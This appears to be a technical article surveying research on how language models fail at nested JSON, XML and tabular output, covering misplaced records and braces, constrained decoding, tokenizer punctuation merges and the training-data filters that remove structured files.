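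Each actual task has 48 records in shuffled order, with four content fields per record, or 192 values in total. The main tree, called "original", has five levels: tenants (the customers of a delivery firm), orders, shipments, packages and addresses. Identifiers repeat, as class c1 does above, so only the full set of grouping fields determines a record's place. The "shallow–wide" tree has two levels, with six tenants and eight orders per tenant. The "deep–narrow" tree also has five levels but branches differently. There are 24 tasks for each tree. Zhang and colleagues gave the tasks to six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off and the most likely token chosen at every step.

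The scores are value preservation and value–path binding accuracy, as for the warehouse record, and the gap between them is the share of values that survived in the wrong place. The first two columns of figures below give these scores for the original tree, and the last three give the number of perfect outputs out of 24:

| Model | Values preserved | Values at the right path | Perfect, original | Perfect, shallow–wide | Perfect, deep–narrow |
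| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 86.0% | 53.1% | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.6% | 83.5% | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.8% | 66.5% | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.2% | 53.4% | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 23 | 24 | 12 |

Gemma 4 12B kept about 187 of the 192 values but put only about 103 of them at the right path. It misplaced the other 84 or so, enough to fill 21 records. A check that only searched the output for each value would have passed nearly all 192 values.

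The gap depends strongly on the number of records. With 16 records in the original tree, the smaller models' two scores were almost equal, and each model solved between 10 and 20 of the 24 tasks. With 32 records, they still preserved over 91% of values but put only 74–83% at the right path, and no model solved more than seven tasks.

The two largest models did clearly worse on the deep–narrow tree than on the original one. Both trees have five levels, so depth can't be the reason. One difference is that the lowest level of the original tree always consists of a sender and a recipient, while that of the deep–narrow tree has numbered addresses, which may be easier to confuse.

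### Records under the wrong parent

If a model swaps Ada's record with Cho's in the school example, the output still has the right shape and all six values, but four of them are in the wrong school. Zhang and colleagues call this a record-assignment error, in which a record sits at a valid path that belongs to a different record.

Misplaced values in the experiments usually moved with their whole record, as the teacher and the room do in the swap. Zhang and colleagues call a misplaced value traceable if it came from only one record and appears once in the output, under its original field name. Of 31,577 misplaced values, 80.8% were traceable, and 98.6% of those had moved with their whole record. Even if every untraceable value had moved alone, whole records would still account for 79.7% of the total. The pattern held when the same 192 values were split into records of two, four or eight fields,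 with 653 of 654 misplaced records moving as a unit.

A test that checks whether each teacher still has the right room would detect almost no errors, because the fields within a record stay together but the record loses its link to its parents.

Similar paths seem to cause many of the swaps. When a record was missing from Qwen3.5 9B's output, another whole record occupied its place 91% of the time. That record's path differed from the missing record's by a single identifier in 86% of cases, compared with about 12% for a record picked at random. When Zhang and colleagues made every identifier unique, the number of records misplaced at other valid paths in the original tree fell from 111 to 8 for Qwen3.5 9B and from 91 to 36 for Ministral. But the number of perfect outputs barely rose, because the models still left records out or put them outside the tree.

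Records near the start of the input were the most likely to be missing from the output. Qwen3.5 9B omitted records in the first fifth of the list 4.3 times as often as the rest, and Gemma 4 12B omitted them 2.9 times as often. Asking the models to check each record's full path before answering did not clearly help.

### Containers closed too early or too late

The other kind of error comes from a misplaced brace. In the correct school document, three braces follow Ben's room number. They close his record, the classes of s1 and s1 itself. Five more come at the end. Moving a single brace changes where s2 lands:

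| Error | Braces after "14" | Braces at the end | Position of s2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3 | 5 | inside `schools`, beside s1 |
| closed too early | 4 | 4 | at the root, beside `schools` |
| left open | 2 | 6 | inside s1 |

All three versions parse and have eight closing braces in these two places. The tasks use only objects, so the type of bracket doesn't distinguish the versions either. A stack code like the one Ji and colleagues traced in Pythia-1B could represent how many objects are open, but not whether the list of schools should end here.

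Gemma 4 12B tended to close containers too early, and Ministral tended to leave them open. In the main test on the original tree, Gemma put 497 records outside the tree and only 8 at other valid paths, which is why it preserved nearly all the records but placed only half of them correctly. A single misplaced brace can displace many records. In a later run, 14 of Gemma's 24 outputs closed a container too early, and 336 records fell outside the tree. These were 24 from each of the 14 outputs, or all the records belonging to the second of the two tenants.

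### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is the obvious tool to try against misplaced braces. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A separate program tracks the output with a stack, as a parser does, and works out which tokens could come next in a valid document. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero. The model's software then picks one of the remaining tokens, and the program updates its stack.

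Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, too many to check one by one at every step, so XGrammar checks most of them in advance. For ordinary JSON, fewer than 1% of the tokens depend on the whole stack, and it checks only those as the model writes. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) can also let a model write freely until it opens a tool call and apply the grammar only from that point on.

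Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the effect as a formula. If the model gives token *s* the probability *P*(*s*), the constrained probability is

*P*′(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / *Z* if the grammar allows *s*, and 0 if it doesn't,

where *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Over a whole answer, the probability of the correct text is its original probability divided by *Z*₁*Z*₂…*Z*ₙ, with one factor for each of its *n* tokens. No factor is greater than 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the grammar permits it and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same.

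The formula also shows that a loose grammar helps little. Suppose the model has just closed s1 and gives a 60% probability to a brace that would wrongly close `schools`, 30% to the correct comma and 10% to tokens that JSON forbids there. A grammar for JSON in general removes only the forbidden tokens, so *Z* is 0.9, and the brace rises to 67% and the comma to 33%. The wrong token is still twice as likely as the right one because both are legal JSON.

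### Grammars against misplaced braces

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 12B and Ministral, using input already sorted into the order of the output so that few records would go to the wrong parent. The "tree shape" grammar fixed the nesting of the containers, the field names and the form of the identifiers, but not which record went where. The strictest grammar also required exactly two tenants. These are the numbers of perfect outputs out of 24:

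| Constraint | Gemma, original | Gemma, deep–narrow | Ministral, original | Ministral, deep–narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| Any valid JSON | 8 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Tree shape | 11 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Tree shape and two tenants | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Requiring valid JSON left the closure errors nearly unchanged, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The tree-shape grammar solved Ministral's problem completely. If a model tries to start s2 before closing s1 in the school example, the grammar rejects it because s1 may contain only `classes`, which leaves the missing brace as the only legal token.

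Gemma's early braces also no longer put records at the root, but its scores hardly changed. One tenant was now missing entirely from 13 of 24 outputs for the original tree and 23 of 24 for the deep–narrow one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemma treats the document as finished at the point where it would otherwise close a container early. But the grammar alone could produce the same result. It allows the early brace because a document with one tenant is valid. After that brace it allows only the end of the document, so Gemma cannot add the second tenant.

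In those cases the constraint arguably made the output worse. The unconstrained output had the second tenant's 24 records in the wrong place, where a program might have recovered them, but the constrained output omitted them entirely. Fixing the number of tenants worked every time because it forbids the early brace. But the developer has to know that number in advance, which may not be possible in a task such as extracting orders from a pile of emails.

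*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports a similar omission. It tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without schema enforcement, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs were valid. With it, all of them were. Enforcement also eliminated one common fault, prices written as text instead of numbers. However, one task needed two function calls, a web search and an email, and the schema required only at least one. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without the constraint. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls under one of the constraint programs, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

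Some studies find that constrained decoding lowers accuracy. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports slightly better results for plain JSON than for constrained JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most such losses to differences in the prompt or the requested format. When they kept both the same in tests of eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or outperformed free generation.

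### Sorting the input and writing out the path

Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no grammar. One is to sort the input records into the order in which they should appear in the output, so that the model doesn't have to gather each group from all over the list. The other is to have the model write each record under its full path:

```
{"/schools/s1/classes/c1": {"teacher": "Ada", "room": "12"},
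 "/schools/s1/classes/c2": {"teacher": "Ben", "room": "14"},
 "/schools/s2/classes/c1": {"teacher": "Cho", "room": "20"}}
```

The model never has more than two objects open here, and a program builds the tree afterwards. Zhang and colleagues predicted that sorting would mainly fix records under the wrong parent and that full paths would mainly fix records outside the tree. They recorded these predictions before generating new tasks. The results are perfect outputs out of 24:

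| Model and tree | Neither remedy | Sorted input | Full paths | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B, original | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, deep–narrow | 0 | 23 | 0 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B, original | 3 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B, deep–narrow | 0 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B, original | 0 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B, deep–narrow | 0 | 2 | 0 | 24 |

Sorting was enough for Qwen, whose errors were almost all records placed under the wrong parent or left out. For the other two models, it removed nearly all of those errors, but more records ended up outside the tree than before. Full paths had the opposite effect. In Gemma's outputs for the original tree, they reduced the number of records outside the tree from 333 to zero, but some records were still under the wrong parent or missing.

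Full paths also make the output longer. With sorted input, they raised Gemma's typical output for the deep–narrow tree from 3,805 tokens to 4,858. With shuffled input, 12 of Qwen's 48 full-path outputs hit the 16,384-token limit and counted as failures.

When Zhang and colleagues sorted the records and then shuffled them within blocks of eight, Qwen solved 10 of 24 tasks, compared with none when the records were fully shuffled and all 24 when they were fully sorted. This supports the idea that Qwen's difficulty is in gathering scattered records.

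The two larger models each attempted 72 tasks, with up to 96 records per task. Without sorting or full paths, Qwen3.5 27B solved 60 and Gemma 4 31B solved 56. With sorting alone, both solved all 72. With full paths alone, Gemma improved slightly to 62 and Qwen fell to 53. Neither model had put any records outside the tree to begin with, so the longer full-path format had little to fix.

### Real records and the limits of the remedies

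For a check on real data, Zhang and colleagues took atoms from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, and asked for them grouped by model, chain, residue and atom. There were 48 tasks with 48 to 66 records each:

| Model | Neither remedy | Sorted input | Full paths | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18 | 48 | 11 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 | 48 | 17 | 48 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 7 | 45 | 33 | 48 |

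Ministral preserved 99.9% of the values but put only 22.0% at the right path. Its braces were correct, and the main cause was a new error, using each atom's serial number as the key where the task called for the atom's name. Sorting also fixed most of these errors, which nobody had predicted.

A second set of real records, bus timetables from Boston, tested sorting alone. With unsorted input, replacing the long trip identifiers with short labels that recur on every route, such as t1 and t2, lowered Gemma's score from 24 of 24 to 17 and Qwen's from 8 to 3. With sorted input, both models solved every task with either kind of label.

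These results strongly support sorting, at least for small open models that answer without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested no closed models, and the strongest models of December 2026 may not need sorting for 48 records. The combined remedy has also had only one trial on real data. Full paths change the length of the output, the number of open brackets and the repetition of keys all at once, so it isn't clear which change accounts for the improvement.

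A more basic limit is that sorting requires the grouping fields, and a program that has them can build the nested document itself. The remedies are therefore most useful for deciding what to ask of a model that extracts records from text. It is probably safest to ask for flat records, each with its grouping fields written out, and then nest them with code. JSONPlacement doesn't test that approach, but full-path output comes close to it.

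### Editing a document that already exists

Much nested output is a revision of an existing file where most records are already in the right place. A model that rewrites the whole file has to place every record again.

*BPMN Assistant* (Licardo, Tanković and Etinger, 2026) tested nine models on diagrams in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard for business process flowcharts that are stored as XML. Each model generated 60 diagrams from written descriptions, once directly in XML and once in a simpler JSON form that a program converted to XML. Average scores were almost the same, 0.72 for JSON and 0.70 for XML, where a higher score means that fewer changes would turn the result into a reference diagram. Two of the 540 JSON outputs were unusable, compared with eleven of the 540 XML outputs.

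Editing separated the two much more clearly. Each model received 40 requests to change an existing diagram, and these are the success rates for five of the nine:

| Model | Through JSON | Directly in XML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 8% |

The model edited the JSON and XML versions in different ways, so these figures don't show that JSON is easier to edit. In the JSON version, the model called small functions that add, delete, move or update one element or redirect one branch, and a program changed the diagram. In the XML version, the model rewrote the whole file, which took 2,630 tokens on average instead of 608. An XML tool with the same functions might have done just as well. GPT-5.1's lead was also only three requests out of 40.

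Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, compares editing methods within a single format. Each of the 83 tasks changed one value in a YAML configuration file, and every model tried each task five times. When the models rewrote the whole file, Gemini 3.7 Flash made exactly the requested change in 2.4% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.6%. Claude's ten failures were on six tasks that it got right in other attempts, so one successful trial would not have revealed the problem.

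Asking Claude for a list of changed lines was no safer. A strict program rejected nearly all of its lists, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A more tolerant program applied 96% of them, but about one in seven of those changes corrupted the file or landed in the wrong place, without an error message.

In Davineni's alternative, the model names only the resource, the field and the new value, and code finds the old value in the text and replaces just those characters. This was right every time, but the test supplied the correct field and value, so the perfect score measures only the code, not how often a model would name the right field. About 80 of the 83 tasks also come from a single file. The paper shows more dependably that a model rewriting a file will sometimes drop or alter a field it was not asked to change, even if it nearly always reproduces the file correctly.

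## How tokenizers cut up brackets, quotes and separators

One token can hold the end of one field and the start of the next, because tokenizers merge characters that often appear side by side, regardless of JSON or XML grammar.

### Byte-pair encoding on a JSON fragment

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma among the many models that use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A BPE tokenizer's vocabulary starts as the 256 possible bytes. A training program then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

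This fragment gives a storage bin at each of three sites:

```
{"Leeds":{"bin":"A"},"York":{"bin":"B"},"Hull":{"bin":"C"}}
```

Suppose a toy tokenizer learns from these 59 bytes alone. It may join punctuation to punctuation and letters to letters, but not one to the other, and if two pairs tie it takes the one that appears first. These are its first nine merges:

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
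| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `"` and `:` | 6 | `":` |
| 2 | `{` and `"` | 4 | `{"` |
| 3 | `":` and `{"` | 3 | `":{"` |
| 4 | `b` and `i` | 3 | `bi` |
| 5 | `bi` and `n` | 3 | `bin` |
| 6 | `":` and `"` | 3 | `":"` |
| 7 | `"` and `}` | 3 | `"}` |
| 8 | `"}` and `,` | 2 | `"},` |
| 9 | `"},` and `"` | 2 | `"},"` |

The fragment now takes 30 tokens. The last new token, `"},"`, closes a string, closes an object, separates two fields and opens the next key. A parser handles those four characters one at a time, but the model receives them as one token. The Hull record ends with `"}` and then `}`, so a model has to learn that `"},"` and `"}` each close one object.

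To encode new text, the tokenizer applies its merges in the same order without counting again. Indenting the same fragment by two spaces per level prevents most of the merges, because line breaks and spaces separate the punctuation. The compact version has a single token, `"},"`, between `A` and `York`, while the indented version has ten tokens there and 87 in total.

The toy tokenizer exaggerates the difference because its training text contained no spaces. Real tokenizers also merge whitespace, as a figure in Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, shows for an indented record about a person. A token of three spaces follows the opening brace and line break, and the next token joins the fourth space to the opening quote. After the key `name`, the closing quote and colon form one token, `":`, and the quote and comma that end the value form another, `",`. Indentation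 separates the braces from the quotes, but the quotes still merge with the spaces, colons and commas beside them. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) warns of JSON tokens that join a quote to content, as in `"London`, or a closing quote to both a comma and a line break.

### Merged brackets in real vocabularies

Geng, Gambhir and colleagues (2024), in *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism*, ran nested brackets through the tokenizer of Llama 2. Leaving out the marker for the start of the text and a leading space, the tokens are:

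| Text | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| `[[]]` | `[`, `[]`, `]` |
| `[[[]]]` | `[[`, `[]`, `]]` |
| `[[[[]]]]` | `[[`, `[`, `[]`, `]]`, `]` |
| `[[[[[]]]]]` | `[[`, `[[`, `[]`, `]]`, `]]` |

The strings of depth 4 and depth 5 both take five tokens, so a model can't distinguish them by counting tokens. It has to learn that `]]` lowers the depth by two, as the merged `))` does in CodeLlama-7B, and that `[]` leaves the depth unchanged.

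In principle, merging characters into tokens does not make nesting harder to recognize. Geng and colleagues prove that if a machine with one stack can recognize a language from its characters, another such machine can recognize it from tokens. The second machine spells out each token and passes the characters to the first. Merging therefore preserves the necessary information, but a trained model still has to learn how each merged token changes the stack.

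Vocabularies differ in how much punctuation they merge. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026), pizza orders in JSON average 45.6 tokens with the tokenizer of Qwen3.5 and 64.7 with that of LFM2.5, whose vocabulary is about a quarter the size. The LFM2.5 count is 42% higher for the JSON and 16% higher for the same orders in plain words.

Less is known about table separators. *ONTO* (2026) proposes a notation with pipes between values, partly on the grounds that a pipe is typically a single token. In CSV, an empty field leaves two commas side by side, and BPE can merge them into one token. A model would then have to learn that this token moves it two columns to the right. This might contribute to skipped fields like the one described for the stock list, but that is a guess.

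### When a prompt stops inside a token

Merged tokens cause trouble when a prompt ends partway through one. Suppose a model was trained on the toy fragment and a developer prompts it with only the beginning, `{"Leeds":{"bin":"A"}`. The tokenizer encodes the last two characters as `"}`. In the training text, it always encoded a quote and a brace followed by a comma as part of `"},"`, and `"}` appeared as a separate token only before the final brace. The model would therefore predict another `}` and close the document after one record.

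In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the partial token problem. In their English example, Llama 3.2 1B gives the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002 after "natural language processin", because the model normally receives "processing" as one token.

They also measured how often a punctuation mark in code ends inside a longer token, using 200 snippets in each of six programming languages. For six of the seven tokenizers tested, the rate was between 50% and 68% in every language. Gemma's tokenizer had much lower rates, from 16.2% for Go to 32.8% for PHP. The paper's text gives 16.98% for Gemma, but that is the tokenizer's figure for Ruby alone.

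To see how much harm this does, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a short Python program and supplied the start of the repetition. Each prompt stopped after a punctuation mark inside a merged token. In the control condition, the prompt stopped at the token boundary just before it. These are the shares of correct continuations:

| Model | Prompt ends inside a token | Prompt ends at a token boundary |
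| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 99.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 5.0% | 99.8% |

The drop is striking for such a trivial task, but the researchers chose only prompts that end inside a token, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Some failures were mild, such as an extra space, which a JSON parser ignores outside strings. In others, the model skipped a character, and a missing comma or brace would make a JSON document invalid.

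Larger models did no better, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokenizer's usual splits more thoroughly, so when a token is split in this way, they assign a lower probability to the continuation the user intended.

The problem rarely affects chat users, because special tokens separate their message from the reply. It can still occur when a developer writes the start of the model's answer, for example to force it to begin with JSON, or supplies the keys and has the model write only the values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested Mistral 7B with a template that supplied the keys. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, was about 25 to 27 for the template outputs, compared with 4.2 when the model wrote everything. They used a single prompt, and the template also changed the wording and spacing.

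One way for software to repair the prompt is token healing, which removes the last token and accepts only continuations that begin with the removed text. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on code from 5.1% to 94.1%. ByteSampler, which accounts for every valid token sequence that covers the prompt, scored 100% but needs about one extra run of the model per prompt. Changes to training may also prevent the problem. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some merged punctuation tokens in its training data for this reason, but published no test of the effect.

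### Edits that change the tokens but not the meaning

Token boundaries might also affect a model that reads a complete text. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tested this by editing Java and Python programs without changing what they do. Eighteen of its 24 editing rules add spaces around symbols, and the other six change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. Nine models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters had to fix bugs, translate programs between the two languages, or summarize a program and rebuild it from the summary. Automated tests checked the resulting code.

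In one example, the tokenizer cuts `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. With a space after the full stop, the tokens become `.` and ` factorial`. The model mistranslated the original program but translated the edited one correctly.

Average accuracy barely changed under most rules because some edits turned right answers wrong and others turned wrong answers right. The averages over all nine models changed by between −2.90 and +0.32 points. Li, Deng and Nie therefore also counted how often an edit changed whether an answer was correct. This happened for 9.26% of the programs changed by naming rules and 8.29% of those changed by spacing rules. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the most accurate model, it happened in 6.09% of cases overall, but in up to 60% under a single rule.

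Larger models were slightly more stable under spacing rules. Results changed in 5.7% to 8.5% of cases for the largest model in each family, compared with 7.1% to 11.0% for the smaller ones. Size made no significant difference under naming rules.

Li, Deng and Nie then compared the internal activity of the 32B Qwen model before and after each edit. At the last token of each edited passage, the two versions had almost nothing in common in the first layer, became more alike in the middle layers, and diverged again at the end. For two spacing rules, including the one that turns `()` into `( )`, they stayed different even in the middle layers. Li, Deng and Nie conclude that the problem starts in the early layers, where the tokens don't match the units of the programming language. But some difference in the first layer is unavoidable, because different tokens have different starting vectors. The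 middle layers are more informative because they show that the model reconciles most of the edits, but not all.

The edits also make the text less familiar. In Java code on GitHub, `()` appears about 144 million times and `( )` only 195,000 times, so a model might make more errors on the rare form however it is tokenized. Keeping the characters fixed and changing only the token boundaries would separate the effect of tokenization from that of unfamiliar text. Li, Deng and Nie cite an experiment of this kind by Zheng and colleagues (2025), in which instruction-tuned models often still performed well on unusual tokenizations, though measurably worse than on the usual ones.

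*On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (Saad, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers took six small code models and combined the internal vectors of tokens that belong to the same word or symbol. This should have helped a good deal if split names were a serious obstacle, but the changes were small. The largest loss was 1.82 points, on detecting security flaws, and translation improved by 2.47 points on a different scale. Token boundaries probably cause some of the changes in TokDrift, but the study can't show how many.

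### Matching tokens to a grammar

Constrained decoding must also handle merged tokens. A JSON grammar uses symbols such as strings, colons and closing braces. A program called a lexer groups characters into these symbols before the parser checks their order. One model token can span several symbols or cover only part of one. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe this mismatch as the main source of complexity in constrained decoding software.

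Their program builds a table in advance that lists, for each state of the lexer and each token, the sequences of symbols that could result. The state matters because the same token can mean quite different things. In JSON, the toy token `"},"` has three readings:

| Position before the token | Effect of `"},"` | Where it is legal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| inside a string | ends the string and its object, then starts a new string | after a value in an object that is inside another container |
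| inside a string, just after an unpaired backslash | adds `"},` to the string, then ends it | in any string |
| outside a string | forms a complete string containing `},` | wherever a string may begin |

During generation, the program looks up the possible sequences of symbols in a table and uses the parser's stack to decide which tokens to allow. Building the table can be slow. Park and colleagues report that earlier tools needed tens of minutes for common grammars, while theirs was 17.71 times faster on average. They also found that some existing tools block tokens they should allow.

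A simpler program might allow only tokens that fit within a single symbol. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model's most likely token at the start of a record about a person combined a space and a quote. The constraint blocked that token, so the model chose a tab instead, then put tabs around most of the punctuation. The output was valid JSON, but formatted in a way the model would hardly ever produce without the constraint.

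This lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when Mistral 7B had to answer in JSON:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No constraint | 41.5% |
| Constraint that ignores merged tokens | 30.8% |
| Constraint aligned with the tokens | 41.8% |

Masking can make a correct answer less likely even when the grammar permits it, although the formula for constrained decoding implies otherwise. The mask applies to tokens, and a badly aligned program accepts the answer's characters while blocking the tokens the model would normally use to write them. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) makes the same point about Outlines, a popular library whose grammar mode had this restriction at the time, and notes that the restriction can change which answer ranks highest.

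### From program code to data files

The GSM8K result is the clearest evidence that misaligned tokens can harm JSON output. It comes from one old model, and the better-aligned program removed the loss. Most of the other evidence concerns program code. Compact JSON packs quotes, braces and commas together much as code does, so prompts that end inside a merged token almost certainly cause similar errors in JSON. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

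Merged punctuation doesn't seem to stop models from writing well-formed JSON, at least in short documents. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to turn spoken pizza orders into JSON. Only 0.3% of the outputs from Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.1% of those from LFM2.5-350M failed to parse, although the second model's tokenizer cuts the same JSON into many more pieces. Another 14.9% and 19.1% parsed but contained the wrong order.

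It is harder to tell whether tokenization contributed to those wrong orders. Ahmed and colleagues compared two compact notations with the same structure and nearly the same number of tokens. One writes `+cheese`, which Qwen's tokenizer cuts into three pieces, and the other writes `extra cheese`, which it cuts into two. Accuracy was higher with the notation that uses words, by 7.8 points for Qwen and 5.4 for LFM2.5. But ordinary words are more familiar from training, and the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of tokenization.

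For XML, the closest evidence is the `.factorial` example, where a change just before a name altered how the tokenizer cut it. The name in `<rate>` follows an angle bracket and the name in `</rate>` follows a slash, so a tokenizer might cut the two differently and make the tags harder for a model to match. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

Re-indenting a JSON file would be a natural counterpart to TokDrift's spacing rules. But if a model did worse on the compact version, the cause could be either the merged tokens or the loss of indentation as a cue to depth. Starting every line with the same number of spaces would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the punctuation apart without showing depth.

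## How much structured data models are trained on

Models may do better with text that was common in their training, which could also explain several of the tokenization results. It would therefore help to know how much JSON, XML and CSV they were trained on. For a few open models, the amount is public and small. Two experiments described below, one on web tables and one on JSON schemas, changed a model's training and then measured its skill with structured data. Most of the other evidence shows only what developers did, so the effect on models has to be inferred.

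### What the filters keep

Public code repositories are an obvious source of whole JSON and XML files. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, describe how they prepared such files for an open model that writes code. After they removed near-duplicates, JSON took up more space than any programming language. They then kept only JSON files of 50 to 5,000 characters in which more than half the characters were letters, which removed about 70% of the files and 98% of the volume. The figures for Python are here for comparison:

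| Format | Before filtering | After filtering | Weight in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSON | 17.0 million files, 338 GB | 4.8 million files, 5.6 GB | 1 GB (0.13%) |
| YAML | 5.3 million files, 28 GB | 4.0 million files, 3.8 GB | 1 GB (0.13%) |
| HTML | 9.5 million files, 147 GB | 3.3 million files, 29 GB | 29 GB (3.8%) |
| Python | 13.0 million files, 64 GB | 12.9 million files, 60 GB | 60 GB (7.9%) |

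The aim was for the model to learn the format without using computing power to memorize the data. This is reasonable because a file of ten thousand sensor readings contains only numbers and the same few brackets and keys, repeated.

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues found that some file types consisted largely of XML, so they dropped every file with an XML declaration in its first 100 characters, except in XSLT, a language that uses XML syntax. Neither XML nor CSV is among the 86 languages they selected. Some XML could still enter through the records of edits to files, where they kept about half of the edits to data formats.

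The rule about letters affects some kinds of JSON much more than others. The warehouse record has 80 characters, of which 31 are letters. That is 39%, so a file containing only this record would fail. This one would pass, with 61%:

```
{"name": "warehouse", "license": "MIT", "private": true}
```

The surviving files are therefore probably mostly settings and package descriptions, and seldom prices, readings or stock levels. They are also short. The average size of a JSON file fell from about 20,000 bytes to 1,200, and a file within the 5,000-character limit can hold only about 60 records like the warehouse one.

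This mixture still contains a lot of JSON syntax, because 0.13% is more than a billion tokens per trillion. But it has few JSON files with hundreds of records. That would fit the finding that models trained on short bracket strings do badly on long ones, but it doesn't show that the filter causes such errors in real files. The table understates the total amount of JSON because program code, notebooks and documentation also contain it.

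Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, chose a different limit for the next version of the model. They removed JSON and YAML files of more than 512 lines to reduce the effect of repeated tokens. Because line count depends on layout, this filter may keep one file and drop another that parses to the same data. With ordinary indentation, the warehouse record takes eight lines, so an array of 64 such records is too long. The same array on a single line passes, because the limit for one line of JSON is 100,000 characters, enough for about 1,200 records. The long arrays that remain will tend to be compact, without the indentation that shows depth.

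Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) removed all CSV and JSON files from *Common Corpus*, calling them data storage formats. They also removed files that are at least 75% digits. The collection has about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text, of which 283 billion are code.

They did include Wikidata, a public database of facts, but rewrote its entries as plain phrases. For example, Wikidata stores one fact as the codes `Q41309`, `P:27` and `Q171150`, which became "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary" in the training text. The phrase keeps the fact, but a model can't learn the original notation from it.

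The three reports explain their filters but don't compare models trained with and without the removed files. A model trained only on Common Corpus would presumably be worse at CSV than one trained on millions of CSV files.

Much less is known about the leading models. In 2024 Lozhkov and colleagues noted that the developers of proprietary models, and of open-weight models such as Mistral and DeepSeekCoder, had not disclosed their training data. Most developers still don't. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, from October 2026, lists web documents, code, science, multilingual text and images as pre-training data, without amounts. It gives proportions only for the text used to build the tokenizer, which was 35% code. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, describing six open models and coming with their pre-training data. The team remarks that other developers of open-weight models rarely release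 theirs. So nobody outside the leading labs can say how many long data files the strongest models of December 2026 were trained on.

### How web pages lose their tables

Most pre-training text comes from web pages, many of which contain tables. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of HTML pages. A program called an extractor then converts each page to plain text and is designed to remove menus and advertisements. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extractors used to build large open datasets and found that the extractors handle tables very differently.

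jusText divides a page into blocks and judges each by features such as its length, its links and its share of common words like "the". It generally removes tables altogether, probably because cells are short and contain few such words. Trafilatura tries to convert tables to Markdown but sometimes loses what was in the cells. Resiliparse puts spaces between the cells and sometimes runs columns together. On one page about a video game, it wrote a power of 80 and an accuracy of 90% as `08080` and `09090%`, perhaps because the page had a hidden sorting value in front of each number.

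Spaces alone can also hide an empty cell. If an extractor leaves no mark for the missing York figure, the earlier stock list becomes:

```
part Leeds York Hull Bath
bolt 40 12 7 3
nut 25 9 14
washer 60 31 22 5
```

This text doesn't show which of the four sites lacks a figure for nuts, so a parser could not determine it. A model trained on many such tables would learn little about how to count separators.

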